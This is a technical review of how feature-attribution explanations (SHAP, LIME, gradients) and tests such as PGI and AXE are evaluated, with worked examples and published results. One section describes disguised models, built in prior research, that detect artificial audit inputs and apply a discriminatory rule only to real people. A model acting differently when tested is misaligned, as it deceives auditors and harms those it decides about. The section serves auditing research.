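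Interactions between features also cause problems for tests that replace values. Shanklin and colleagues describe a credit model in which a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only if both are present. Late payments add 3 by themselves. A Shapley method splits the joint effect, giving 2 to each of the interacting factors, and so ranks late payments above both. But correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, while correcting the late payments would lower it by only 3. Splitting the effect makes sense for sharing out responsibility, but the resulting order is wrong for an applicant who wants to know which single correction would help most.

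### Do such tests favour certain explainers?

Rawal and colleagues argue that a test of this kind may do no more than encode a preference for a particular attribution method. They consider tests that take artificial points n around the input x and compare the model's output at each point with a straight-line forecast:

forecast(n) = f(x) + φ · (n − x)

Here φ is the attribution, used as a set of slopes. For any artificial points and measure of error the tester chooses, some φ minimizes the average error, so a method defined to return that φ gets the best score by construction. As with infidelity, the choice of points determines which method scores best. For Gaussian noise and squared errors, it is a form of LIME, which approaches the gradient as the noise shrinks. For suitably weighted swaps between the input's values and average values, it is SHAP.

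The argument fits infidelity, which compares forecasts with outputs. They also apply it to PGI, treating PGI as LIME with absolute instead of squared errors, but it doesn't quite work there because PGI uses only the ranking. In the example of x₁² + 0.3x₂, a straight line fitted to symmetrical noise has a slope of 0 for x₁, so LIME ranks x₁ last at any σ, but at σ = 0.5 the ranking with the best PGI score puts it first. A weaker version of the argument does hold for PGI. If the model is close to linear over the range of the noise, the gradient's ranking gets the best score, or very nearly.

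Han and colleagues prove a more general result, which they call a no free lunch theorem. They show that eight common attribution methods all approximate the model with a simple function, usually a linear one, and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any such function could achieve over all inputs. Even if an explanation is accurate in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. They prove this by taking an input where the explanation's error is at least d and building a neighbourhood that contains it.

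If the model is linear, d is 0 and the theorem rules nothing out, but the gradient and SHAP can still get opposite verdicts, as in the worked example above. Han and colleagues show that in a linear model, methods that add noise recover the weights, while methods that shrink features towards zero or switch them off recover each weight times the feature's value.

Any test with a definite target has a best possible answer. This becomes a defect if people treat the score as a neutral verdict on all explanations. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, argue that a test can fairly evaluate an attribution only if the two have compatible goals. They consider the weights of a linear model and the weights times the inputs equally important explanations.

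### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that contribution scores can be useless for answering questions about local sensitivity. The theorems cover every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness is the adding-up property described earlier for Integrated Gradients. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions that each depend on a single feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

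For example, suppose a model has one feature, the baseline is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the input is x = 0.1. By completeness, the feature's score must equal f(0.1) minus the model's average output over the baseline. Raising or lowering the output only outside the range from −0.1 to 0.3 changes that average but leaves the model the same near the input. The score can therefore take any value, whether the output near 0.1 is rising, falling or flat.

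Bilodeau and colleagues prove the same for models with many features. The model class must be rich enough to contain certain simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks of reasonable size are, and the baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood in question. They then consider a user who looks at a feature's score and guesses which of two local behaviours the model has, for instance whether its output rises or falls as the feature increases. Sensitivity is the probability of guessing right when one behaviour is true, and specificity is the probability when the other is true, each for the least favourable model. The theorem is

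sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss also achieves a sum of 1. But when the task is to tell whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature, the gradient scores 1 on both measures.

Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to think the worst-case theorem matters for typical models too. First, they take one-feature models of the form axⁿ − x and draw a at random from a normal distribution. They show that at x = 1, given a mild condition on the baseline, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. Second, they trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and varied single features by up to 10 per cent of their range to see how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did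 much better, but on images no method clearly beat guessing.

These results limit what PGI can show about SHAP. Two models can behave identically wherever the noise is likely to reach, and so have almost the same prediction gaps, while their correct SHAP scores differ by any amount. A low PGI is therefore evidence that the ranking is a poor guide to how small changes affect the prediction, but not that the SHAP scores were computed wrongly or misstate the contributions. People do use SHAP as a guide to small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured survival benefit. A score of zero doesn't imply this, because effects in different directions can cancel in the average.

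The later paper *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* finds that common attributions become informative if the user knows that the model is simple or robust enough.

The same 2025 paper shows that under weak assumptions, or none, they give the user no new information about it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves separately that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

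### The case for testing local sensitivity

Defenders of perturbation tests can accept all of this and still argue that local sensitivity is worth testing. If the refused applicant in the loan example asks which small change would alter the decision, a raise wouldn't help, so PGI correctly gives a better score to an attribution that ranks income last. An engineer checking whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis also wants to know how the output responds to a change.

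Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues go further and hold that an explanation should describe the model's local behaviour. Their method, VARSHAP, scores a feature by how much the variance of the output falls when that feature stays fixed while the others receive noise. In a linear model, the size of the score is the feature's squared weight, wⱼ², times the variance of its noise, so the ranking matches that of |wⱼ| if the noise has the same variance for every feature.

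The VARSHAP paper describes a simulation with three groups of patients, A, B and C. In one version of the data, the outcome was x₁ + 0.2x₂ for everyone. In another, group C followed a different formula. For a patient at the centre of group A, where the formula was the same in both versions, SHAP's score for x₂ changed from positive to negative, while the scores from VARSHAP and LIME stayed much the same. The paper presents this as a flaw in SHAP, but someone who wants to know why a patient's prediction differs from the average should expect the answer to change when the average changes.

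Others fault the gradient methods instead. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) calls plain gradients and SmoothGrad unsuitable for measuring a feature's effect on an individual prediction. In its regression example, both methods gave each linear effect a score of about 1, regardless of the feature's value. Sundararajan and colleagues object to plain gradients because they can break an axiom: if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score. The gradient breaks this axiom when the function is flat at the input, as with the loan model's cap on income. With small enough noise, the prediction gap is also practically 0 there, so PGI would reward an attribution that breaks the axiom.

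Shanklin and colleagues argue that what an attribution claims about the model depends on how it is used. A reader can take it as a forecast of how the output will change, as a ranking, or as a selection of important features, and whether it is faithful depends on which of these the reader has in mind. They class PGI as a test of dependence, which checks whether disturbing the named features moves the output. On this view, PGI suits an explanation meant to identify what the prediction is sensitive to, and a low score doesn't refute an explanation meant to do something else.

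If the goal is to measure local sensitivity, there may be little need for an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly. They calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to check whether a 5 per cent change in ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, can move the output by more than 1 per cent. The check never raises a false alarm and detects more than 90 per cent of real effects, provided the model's slope stays within a known limit. A tester who has computed the prediction gap for every feature can also rank the features by local sensitivity without SHAP or the gradient.

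The main problem is the label. OpenXAI presents PGI as a measure of faithfulness, so a reader who sees SHAP near the bottom may conclude that SHAP misrepresents the model. "Local sensitivity at σ = 0.1, after min-max scaling" would be a more accurate name for the column. The name should include the noise scale and the scaling because a different σ can put a different feature first, as it does for x₁² + 0.3x₂.

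## Experiments where the right explanation is known

The formula for linear models shows which rankings get a high PGI. To check whether high-scoring attributions are correct, researchers need a model whose correct attribution they already know. They have mostly used logistic regressions, whose coefficients they can read, or models they built to rely on one chosen feature.

### OpenXAI's logistic regressions

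Agarwal and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each dataset in OpenXAI and treated its coefficients as the correct attribution for every input. The table shows each method's PGI and the rank correlation between its scores and the coefficients. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The Adult Income model predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year.

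| Method | HELOC: PGI | HELOC: correlation with coefficients | Adult Income: PGI | Adult Income: correlation with coefficients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | 0.076 | 1.000 | 0.124 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.076 | 0.946 | 0.126 | 0.876 |
| Gradient times input | 0.046 | 0.291 | 0.062 | 0.215 |
| SHAP | 0.045 | 0.291 | 0.062 | 0.319 |
| Random ranking | 0.039 | 0.002 | 0.043 | 0.003 |

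The methods that recover the coefficients get high scores, and the others do only somewhat better than chance. This is weaker evidence for PGI than it looks, because the answer key is the same ranking that gets the highest PGI score in a logistic regression, which made the result nearly certain. The experiment can't show whether the coefficients were the right answer key. SHAP does worse on both measures because its scores depend on the applicant's own values as well as the weights.

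The agreement is weaker on data with many discrete features, where the test flips values instead of adding Gaussian noise. On Adult Income, LIME gets a slightly higher PGI than the gradient although it matches the coefficients less well. On German Credit, SHAP's ranking has a correlation of −0.001 with the coefficients, no better than a random ranking. Yet its PGI is 0.026, the same as the gradient's, while a random ranking gets 0.011. PGU does separate the two methods, at 0.040 for SHAP and 0.035 for the gradient.

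A neural network has no coefficients to check the attributions against, so its results show only how the methods rank on PGI. For a network that predicts diabetes in the Pima Indians dataset, the three gradient methods in the table's first row and LIME all score 0.074, SHAP scores 0.056 and a random ranking scores 0.034. The test set has only about 150 patients, and the standard errors are 0.004 to 0.007. SHAP does worse on the Adult Income network, scoring 0.068 against 0.069 for the random ranking and 0.230 for the gradient. On the German Credit network the order reverses, with gradient times input at 0.065 and SHAP at 0.063, ahead of the gradient and LIME at 0.056.

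LIME and SmoothGrad may have had an advantage in all these comparisons, because they used the same noise scale as the test and so sampled the neighbourhood in which it scored them. The advantage can't have been large, because the plain gradient, which uses no noise, nearly always ties with them. This suggests that the networks are close to linear within that neighbourhood.

Agarwal and colleagues also tried to create data for which any accurate model must use known features. Their generator draws 20 independent features in ten well-separated clusters, and in each cluster about a quarter of the features, chosen at random, determine the label. They argue that the most accurate possible model must rely on those features. Their network reached 90 per cent accuracy and their logistic regression 82 per cent, so the argument doesn't strictly apply to either. A logistic regression also has only one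 set of coefficients, while the correct features differ from cluster to cluster. The published results for this dataset nevertheless treat the regression's coefficients as the correct explanation, rather than the features that generated the labels.

### Shuffling correct explanations between rows

Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, defined the right explanation differently and reached a less favourable conclusion. They trained a logistic regression on an artificial dataset of 1,000 rows and 24 numerical features. For each row, they took the correct attribution to be each feature's coefficient times its value. They then shuffled a growing share of these attributions between rows, from none to all, so that more and more rows had another row's explanation. A valid test should give a worse score each time the share grows.

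One experiment compared three tests as more and more rows were shuffled. The area under an ablation curve got worse at every step, as it should. A second measure, which compares the overall shape of different sets of explanations, hardly changed until more than half the rows were shuffled. PGI, with a noise scale of 0.1, didn't change consistently with the share of shuffled rows.

*BASED-XAI* (Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues, 2022) describes how to compute an ablation curve. The tester ranks the features separately for each row, replaces the top-ranked feature in every row with a substitute such as that feature's median, and measures how well the model still predicts the true labels. The tester then does the same with the second-ranked feature, keeping the earlier replacement, and continues until every feature has been replaced. If the explanations are good, performance falls quickly at first.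 Unlike PGI, this test needs the true labels, and it replaces each feature's value instead of shifting it slightly.

That last difference explains the result. Suppose the model is f = 2x₁ + x₂ and there are two applicants, A at (0.1, 0.9) and B at (0.8, 0.1). Coefficient times value gives 0.2 and 0.9 for A, so x₂ ranks first, and 1.6 and 0.1 for B, so x₁ ranks first. For either applicant, noise with σ = 0.1 changes the output by 0.16 on average when added to x₁ and by 0.08 when added to x₂. At k = 1, the correct explanations score 0.08 for A and 0.16 for B, an average of 0.12. Swapping the two explanations swaps the scores and leaves the average at 0.12. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero instead changes the output by 0.9 for A and 1.6 for B with the correct explanations, but only by 0.2 and 0.1 after the swap.

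In a linear model, shuffling explanations between rows can't change the average PGI. In a logistic regression, the gap also depends on how close each prediction is to 0.5, so the average can change slightly, but we have no reason to expect it to fall steadily. Barr and colleagues' result matches what the linear derivation predicts, so it isn't evidence of a fault in how they ran the test.

OpenXAI's table supports the same conclusion. For a logistic regression, gradient times input ranks features exactly by coefficient times value, so it gives the explanations that Barr and colleagues call correct. Its PGI on HELOC is 0.046, compared with 0.039 for a random ranking, so shuffling could have lowered the score only slightly.

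The two papers agree that PGI gives higher scores to attributions that match the coefficients and is barely affected by how those coefficients combine with an individual's values. They disagree about whether a correct attribution should reflect the coefficients alone or that combination, and each answer key suits a different test. Neither experiment can settle this, because each assumes an answer from the start. If Barr and colleagues had used the coefficients as their key, every row would have had the same correct attribution, and shuffling would have changed nothing for any test to detect.

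Barr and colleagues' key seems the better of the two for explaining why a particular applicant was refused, because it at least gives an answer specific to that person, even if the answer can be wrong. But it depends on where each feature's zero is set. Recording a person's year of birth instead of their age changes the product of coefficient and value, although the model's predictions stay the same. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses the version of SHAP that multiplies the coefficient by the feature's distance from its mean, which removes this problem but makes the key depend on the population.

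The success of the ablation curve also comes from a single artificial dataset and one model. Hameed and colleagues found that the choice of replacement values can distort such curves badly. When they replaced feature values with the most distant ones available, altering about 15 per cent of the features was enough to push performance on their artificial data below that of a model trained on shuffled labels. They conclude that a steep fall in performance doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is good.

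### Models that behave differently when tested

A third way to know the right explanation is to build a model whose decisions depend on one feature and to hide that dependence. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built such models to show that a dishonest company could get a discriminatory system past an auditor. LIME and SHAP both query the model on artificial inputs, which often look different from real ones. A model that can detect these inputs can produce different outputs for the auditor than for real people.

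The disguised model has three parts:

- a biased rule, which decides by race or sex alone
- an innocuous rule, which decides by some other feature, called the foil
- a detector, which estimates whether an input is real or artificial

The model applies the biased rule if the detector classifies an input as real, and the innocuous one otherwise. Slack and colleagues trained the detector, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), to tell real records from altered copies of them. For the version meant to fool LIME, they made the copies by adding Gaussian noise to every feature. For the SHAP version, they replaced random subsets of features with typical values from the data.

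They tested the attack on three datasets: German Credit, COMPAS (the criminal records of 6,172 defendants in Florida), and Communities and Crime (data on 1,994 American communities). With one foil, LIME ranked the foil first for every test input in the two crime datasets and for 91 per cent in German Credit. For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0 and the foil's from 0 to 0.42. The attack was less effective against SHAP. With one foil, it moved SHAP's top rank from the sensitive feature to the foil for 84 to 100 per cent of inputs, depending on the dataset. With two foils, it kept race out of first place for only about 70 per cent.

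PGI also queries the model on noisy inputs, so the same trick might work on it. Rawal and colleagues tested this on ten disguised models from the attack. For each model, they wrote explanations by hand, each naming one feature as the most important: the protected feature (race or sex), a foil, or some other feature. A test passed if it gave the correct explanation, which names the protected feature, a better score than those naming a foil. The table gives the PGI scores at k = 1. For models with two foils, it shows the higher of the two foil scores.

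| Dataset | Built to fool | Foils | Protected feature | Best foil | Other features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German Credit | LIME | 1 | 0.032 | 0.148 | 0.018 |
| German Credit | SHAP | 1 | 0.037 | 0 | 0.037 |
| COMPAS | LIME | 1 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.067 |
| COMPAS | SHAP | 1 | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.009 |
| COMPAS | LIME | 2 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.075 |
| COMPAS | SHAP | 2 | 0.005 | 0.041 | 0.010 |
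| Communities and Crime | LIME | 1 | 0.103 | 0 | 0.029 |
| Communities and Crime | SHAP | 1 | 0.089 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Communities and Crime | LIME | 2 | 0.101 | 0.001 | 0.034 |
| Communities and Crime | SHAP | 2 | 0.094 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

PGI passed seven of its ten checks and PGU passed three, for a total of ten out of twenty. Random guessing would pass about 40% of the checks, because in four of the models a guess has to beat two foils. PGI's seven passes also overstate how well it did. In two of them, both on COMPAS, features that neither rule uses score more than ten times as high as race, and in a third such features tie with the protected feature. PGI clearly ranks the protected feature first only on Communities and Crime.

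An unused feature can get such a high score because of the detector. Suppose the biased rule outputs 1 for a defendant, and the test adds noise to the defendant's age. If the detector classifies the altered record as artificial, the model switches to the innocuous rule, which may output 0. The test then records a change of 1 and attributes it to age, although neither rule uses age. The size of a feature's gap depends largely on how easily the detector can recognize records in which that feature has been altered. The gap is strictly correct, because the model does depend on age through the detector, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know what determines the model's output for real defendants.

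This affects PGU even more, because PGU adds noise to all the features but one, which gives the detector more changes to pick up. For the models built to fool LIME, PGU is around 0.5 whichever feature the explanation ranks first, as one would expect if nearly every noisy input goes to the innocuous rule and that rule disagrees with the biased one about half the time. As a result, some of PGU's failures are narrow. On one COMPAS model, it is 0.481 for race and 0.479 for the foil, where lower is better.

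The right explanation is less certain for the SHAP versions than for the LIME versions. Slack and colleagues report that their LIME versions gave the same prediction as the biased rule for every real test input. The SHAP versions did so for 91 per cent of inputs on COMPAS, 80 per cent on German Credit and 75 per cent on Communities and Crime. Where the predictions differ, the model must have misclassified a real input as artificial and used the foil, so the explanation naming the foil is correct for that input.

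### AXE and the problem of unused features

Rawal and colleagues designed their own test, AXE, to avoid artificial inputs altogether. An explanation gets a good score if the features it names are enough to predict the model's output. They based this on user studies in which people found explanations useful when these helped them to anticipate what a model would do. For a model that outputs 0 or 1, AXE works as follows:

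1. Record the model's prediction for every row of a real dataset.
2. Take one row and its attribution, and choose the n features with the largest absolute scores.
3. Ignore all the other columns and find the k rows that are most similar to this one on the chosen features.
4. Predict the model's output for the row by a majority vote of the model's outputs for those k neighbours.
5. Compare this with the model's real output for the row.
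6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every row, with each row's own attribution, and report the share of correct predictions.

The search in step 3 needs to exclude the row itself, a detail the published algorithm omits. A row is always its own closest match, so if it stays in, k = 1 gives almost every explanation a perfect score.

AXE passed all ten checks. It scored explanations that named the protected feature between 0.955 and 1, and all others at most 0.793. The disguise can't affect AXE because the model never receives an altered input. In the four-cluster example, where PGI needed wide noise to identify x₁, AXE scores the correct explanation about 1 and the wrong one about 0.5 for a wide range of k. For the diabetes patient whose explanations contradicted each other, with n = 4 and k = 5, it scores SHAP 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4. This order is nearly the opposite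 of OpenXAI's PGI results for a network trained on the same dataset, where only the random ranking did worse than SHAP, but one patient is weak evidence.

The ten checks were easy for AXE because each model decided real cases by a single feature, so that feature alone predicts nearly all the outputs. In the two crime datasets, Slack and colleagues had also generated the foils to be uncorrelated with race. Even so, on the COMPAS models built to fool LIME, AXE gave the foil a puzzling score of about 0.74, compared with 0.53 for other features. A feature unrelated to race should do little better than chance.

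A harder case is a feature that the model ignores but that is correlated with one it uses. AXE measures how well a feature predicts the output, and such a feature can predict it very well. Suppose a model outputs 1 when x₁ + 0.3x₂ is above 0, and a third feature, x₃, has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. The features are normally distributed with the same spread, and x₂ is independent of the other two. With plenty of data and a large k, AXE at n = 1 approaches these scores:

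| Feature named | Does the model use it? | AXE score | Does noise on it change the output? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | Yes | 0.91 | Yes |
| x₂ | Yes | 0.59 | Yes |
| x₃ | No | 0.83 | Never |

AXE ranks the unused x₃ well above x₂, which the model does use. This error can't occur with PGI, because adding noise to x₃ always gives a gap of exactly 0.

Chen and colleagues describe a real model with such a feature. They trained a linear model on health records from 25,535 Americans to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. They then compared two versions of SHAP. The version that breaks the correlations between features when computing each feature's contribution gave body mass index a score of 0. The version that keeps those correlations gave it some of the credit, even though the model never receives it. They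 didn't test AXE, but it relies on the same correlations and could make the same error.

In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) present AXE as a way to distinguish between models. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions but may reach them differently. The disguised model and the openly biased one form such a set, and they argue that both should get the same explanation for real people. They use the same ten checks as in 2025 as their experimental evidence.

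The objection about unused features is more serious in this setting. AXE uses only the dataset, the model's predictions for it and the explanations. If one model uses waist circumference and another uses body mass index, but they make the same predictions for everyone in the dataset, any given explanation gets the same AXE score for both. Rawal and colleagues hold that a good test should reveal differences in how models work, but AXE can reveal them only where they change a prediction in the dataset.

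Chen and colleagues argue that credit for an unused feature is sometimes useful. If a bank removes race from its model but the model still picks it up through correlated features, an attribution that gives race some credit could alert an auditor. For most explanations, including those for refused loan applicants, they suggest crediting only features the model uses. They tested this on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, by setting each applicant's highest-ranked features, one at a time, to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they used rankings from the version of SHAP that ignores correlations, because the other version sometimes gave high ranks to features that had no effect on the model.

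## Correlated inputs: theory and simulations

PGI draws the noise for each feature separately, but features in real data are rarely independent. People with high incomes tend to have high credit limits, and a person's years of employment cannot exceed their age. Noise that ignores these relations creates combinations that are rare or absent in the training data. The disguised models in the previous section were built to behave differently on such inputs, but ordinary models can do so too.

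### How noise separates two correlated features

Suppose income and credit limit are both standardised, so that each has a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is ρ. Noise on income alone changes how far apart the two usually are:

standard deviation of the difference = √(2(1 − ρ) + σ²)

| Correlation | In the data | After noise of σ = 0.1 | After noise of σ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
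| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 1.05 |
| 0.999 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

At a correlation of 0.95, noise of σ = 1 more than triples the usual difference between income and credit limit, so many of the altered applicants have a combination of the two that hardly ever occurs. Noise of σ = 0.1 barely changes the difference. Small noise therefore limits the problem, but how small it must be depends on the correlation. At 0.999, even σ = 0.1 more than doubles the usual difference.

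The σ = 0.1 in OpenXAI is also larger than the σ in this table, because it is a tenth of the feature's range. If the range covers six standard deviations, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 in the table's units, and the difference for a correlation of 0.95 rises from 0.32 to 0.68.

Making σ smaller has a price, as the threshold model showed earlier: the test misses anything the model does further away.

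### Models that agree on real applicants

Suppose a bank records each applicant's income twice, once as stated on the form and once from the tax return, and the two figures have a correlation of 0.999. Model A adds them, with weights (1, 1). Model B doubles the stated figure and ignores the tax return, with weights (2, 0). The models make practically the same predictions for real applicants, since their outputs typically differ by about 0.04 and have a standard deviation of about 2.

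At σ = 0.1, adding noise to only the stated income gives a prediction gap of 0.08 for model A and 0.16 for model B. Adding noise to only the tax return gives 0.08 for A and 0 for B. If the test instead adds noise to both figures with the same correlation as in the data, the gap is 0.16 for both models.

PGI correctly shows that the models work differently. This matters if an applicant might lie on the form, because a false figure would change model A's output only half as much as model B's. If the two figures always agree, the difference affects no one. Which model the bank gets may depend on the training method. Lasso, a way of fitting linear models with few non-zero weights, tends to pick single features out of a correlated group, as Chen and colleagues point out, whereas the related method Elastic Net spreads the weight across the group.

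When two positively correlated features have opposite weights, independent noise changes the prediction more than noise with the data's correlation does. For a model with weights of 5 and −5 on two features with a correlation of 0.95, independent noise of σ = 0.1 on both gives a prediction gap of 0.56. Correlated noise of the same size gives 0.13, because the two features mostly move together and their effects largely cancel.

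This can change which feature looks most important. If the model also has a third, independent feature with a weight of 2, that feature moves the output by a standard deviation of 2 across real applicants, while the correlated pair together moves it by only 1.58. Yet adding noise to either member of the pair alone produces a gap of 0.40, compared with 0.16 for the third feature, so an attribution has to rank the third feature last to get the best PGI.

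### Simulations with shuffled features

The best-known simulations of this problem come from Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*. A later version, with Zhou as a third author, is titled *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*. The paper studies permutation importance, which shuffles one column of a dataset between rows and measures how much the model's error increases. Unlike PGI, permutation importance needs the true labels and describes a whole dataset instead of one prediction, but both methods change a feature without regard to the others.

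They generated data from a known formula with ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + a little noise

In one version all the features were independent, and in the other x₁ and x₂ had a correlation parameter of 0.9. For each version they generated 2,000 rows, trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear regression, and ranked the features by permutation importance. They repeated this 50 times.

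With independent features, all three models gave the ranking that the weights imply, with x₁ to x₅ tied. With the correlation, the forests and neural networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, which have the same weight. They often ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₉ as well, although x₉ has a 20 per cent larger weight. The linear regressions kept the correct order.

A second experiment lowered the weights of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8 and varied the correlation and the amount of data. With few rows, even weak correlations made the pair look more important than x₃, x₄ and x₅. More data removed this error for weak correlations but not for strong ones. With features ranked from least to most important, the pair should have had an average rank of 4, but at strong correlations it stayed at 5 or above, even with 5,000 rows.

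To find the cause, Hooker and Mentch trained forests on data where y depended only on x₁, and x₂ was a correlated feature with no effect. A tree in a forest divides the inputs into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training rows in each box. No training rows combine a low x₁ with a high x₂, so the box that covers this corner also includes rows where both features are low or rows where both are high, depending on the tree. When shuffling gives a high x₂ to a row where both features were low, some trees therefore predict as if x₁ were high too. The neural networks had a different problem, as their predictions far from the data varied a lot from one trained network to the next.

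Both problems come from extrapolation, which means predicting for inputs outside the range of the training data. A linear regression extrapolates along the same straight line, and Hooker and Mentch prove that its expected permutation importance depends only on each feature's weight and spread:

importance of feature j = 2wⱼ² × Σ(xⱼ − mean of xⱼ)², summed over the rows

Whether these simulations show that permutation importance is wrong, as they are often taken to, depends on what it is supposed to measure. Hooker and Mentch compare the scores with the formula that generated the data, which is not the same as the forest. The forest's output really does depend on x₂ in the empty corners, so a test that detects this dependence is describing the forest correctly. They also note that the correlation strengthens the joint signal from x₁ and x₂, so the trees split on at least one of the two more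 often. Part of the extra importance may therefore reflect how the forest treats ordinary inputs.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-feature experiment and got a different result for neural networks. With ordinary shuffling, raising the correlation to 0.9 hardly changed the importance of x₁ and x₂ for the networks, and inflated it only for the random forests. The networks had an average squared error of about 0.01, which is the variance of the noise in the data, so they had learned the formula almost perfectly. The earlier networks probably showed inflated importance because they fitted less well.

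Correlated inputs should affect PGI less than these experiments suggest. In the simulated data, the difference between x₁ and x₂ has a standard deviation of about 0.13. Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to one of them raises this to 0.17, while shuffling raises it to 0.41. Hooker and Mentch say that methods that stay near the observed data, such as gradients, avoid extrapolation but can miss a threshold far from every data point.

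Unrealistic inputs can distort importance scores even for linear models. Borgonovo and colleagues also fitted a linear regression with products of pairs of features to the Boston Housing data, which cover 506 areas of the city. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots increased the squared error by about 220, although the variance of the house prices is only 84. When they restricted the shuffling to realistic values, the increase fell to 0.72, and other features became the most important. SHAP scores were also distorted. For one area with a predicted price of 6.0 (in thousands of dollars), SHAP gave the tax rate a score of 448 because it averaged over altered inputs for which the model predicted prices as low as −1,000. The neural network and the random forest were much less affected overall.

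### The dispute over impossible inputs

An interventional perturbation draws a feature's new value without regard to the other features, as PGI and ordinary shuffling do. A conditional perturbation draws it from the values that are plausible given the other features. The two versions of SHAP in the previous section differ in the same way, and Sarpong and Commey note that they agree only if the features are independent. Most of the argument about which approach is right has been about SHAP, but it also applies to perturbation tests.

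Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional choice. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output, so one finds an input's effect by setting it to a new value and leaving the others unchanged. Income and credit limit may have common causes in the world, but the model can be run on any combination of the two.

They illustrate this with a model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, on data where both features are 0 or 1 and always equal. The average output is 0.5. For a person with both features equal to 1, learning x₂ first under conditional SHAP raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, because x₂ reveals x₁. Learning x₂ after x₁ adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, x₂ gets 0.25, the same as x₁, although the model never uses it. Interventional SHAP gives x₁ the whole 0.5 and x₂ nothing.

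This argument applies only to the model's output. *Null importance* (2026) defines a feature as causally null if setting it to any value leaves the distribution of the outcome unchanged. If the outcome is whether people repay their loans, querying the bank's model can't show that a feature is causally null, however realistic the inputs are.

On the other side, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that assuming independence "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model. In a linear model with three normally distributed features, all the conditional versions of SHAP they tested were more accurate than its usual approximation once the correlation exceeded 0.05.

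Janzing and colleagues also tested linear models with normally distributed features, and found that the interventional version was the accurate one. The two papers disagree only because they define the right answer differently. Aas and colleagues measure error against the conditional Shapley values. Janzing and colleagues measure it against each feature's weight times its deviation from the mean, which is exactly what interventional SHAP gives for a linear model. Each result follows almost directly from the definition used, as with the logistic regressions in the previous section.

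Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, offer arguments that depend less on such a choice. The data manifold is the region of the input space where real data lie. A model is not trained outside this region and may do anything there, so they call explanations based on inputs from outside it a "garbage-in-garbage-out problem". They add that if other features determine a person's sex, a developer can replace the sex column in the model with a formula based on those features. The new model makes the same decisions about real people, but interventional SHAP gives sex a score of 0.

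To demonstrate this, they trained a neural network to predict whether people earn more than 50,000 dollars, then trained it further with a penalty for using the sex column. The second network agreed with the first on 98.5 per cent of the data. Interventional SHAP gave sex a score of 0 for the second network, while conditional SHAP explained both networks similarly. Adding noise to the sex column would also give the second network a prediction gap close to 0. This is a serious concern for an auditor, but the 98.5 per cent agreement doesn't prove that the second network infers sex from other columns. If the first network used sex only in borderline cases, ignoring it would also change few predictions.

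Their other experiment has a clearer right answer. They generated 10,000 rows with 20 features that are normally either all near 0 or all near 1. In 1 per cent of the rows, the first five features had the opposite value from the other 15, and a model learned to detect these outliers perfectly. A correct explanation of an outlier should rank those five features highest. Interventional SHAP didn't for a quarter of the outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two-thirds when the data had more. Conditional SHAP failed far less often. Interventional SHAP mixes values from different rows, which itself creates outliers. Adding independent noise to one feature at a time could cause the same problem for PGI, since a detector of this kind responds to any feature that no longer matches the others.

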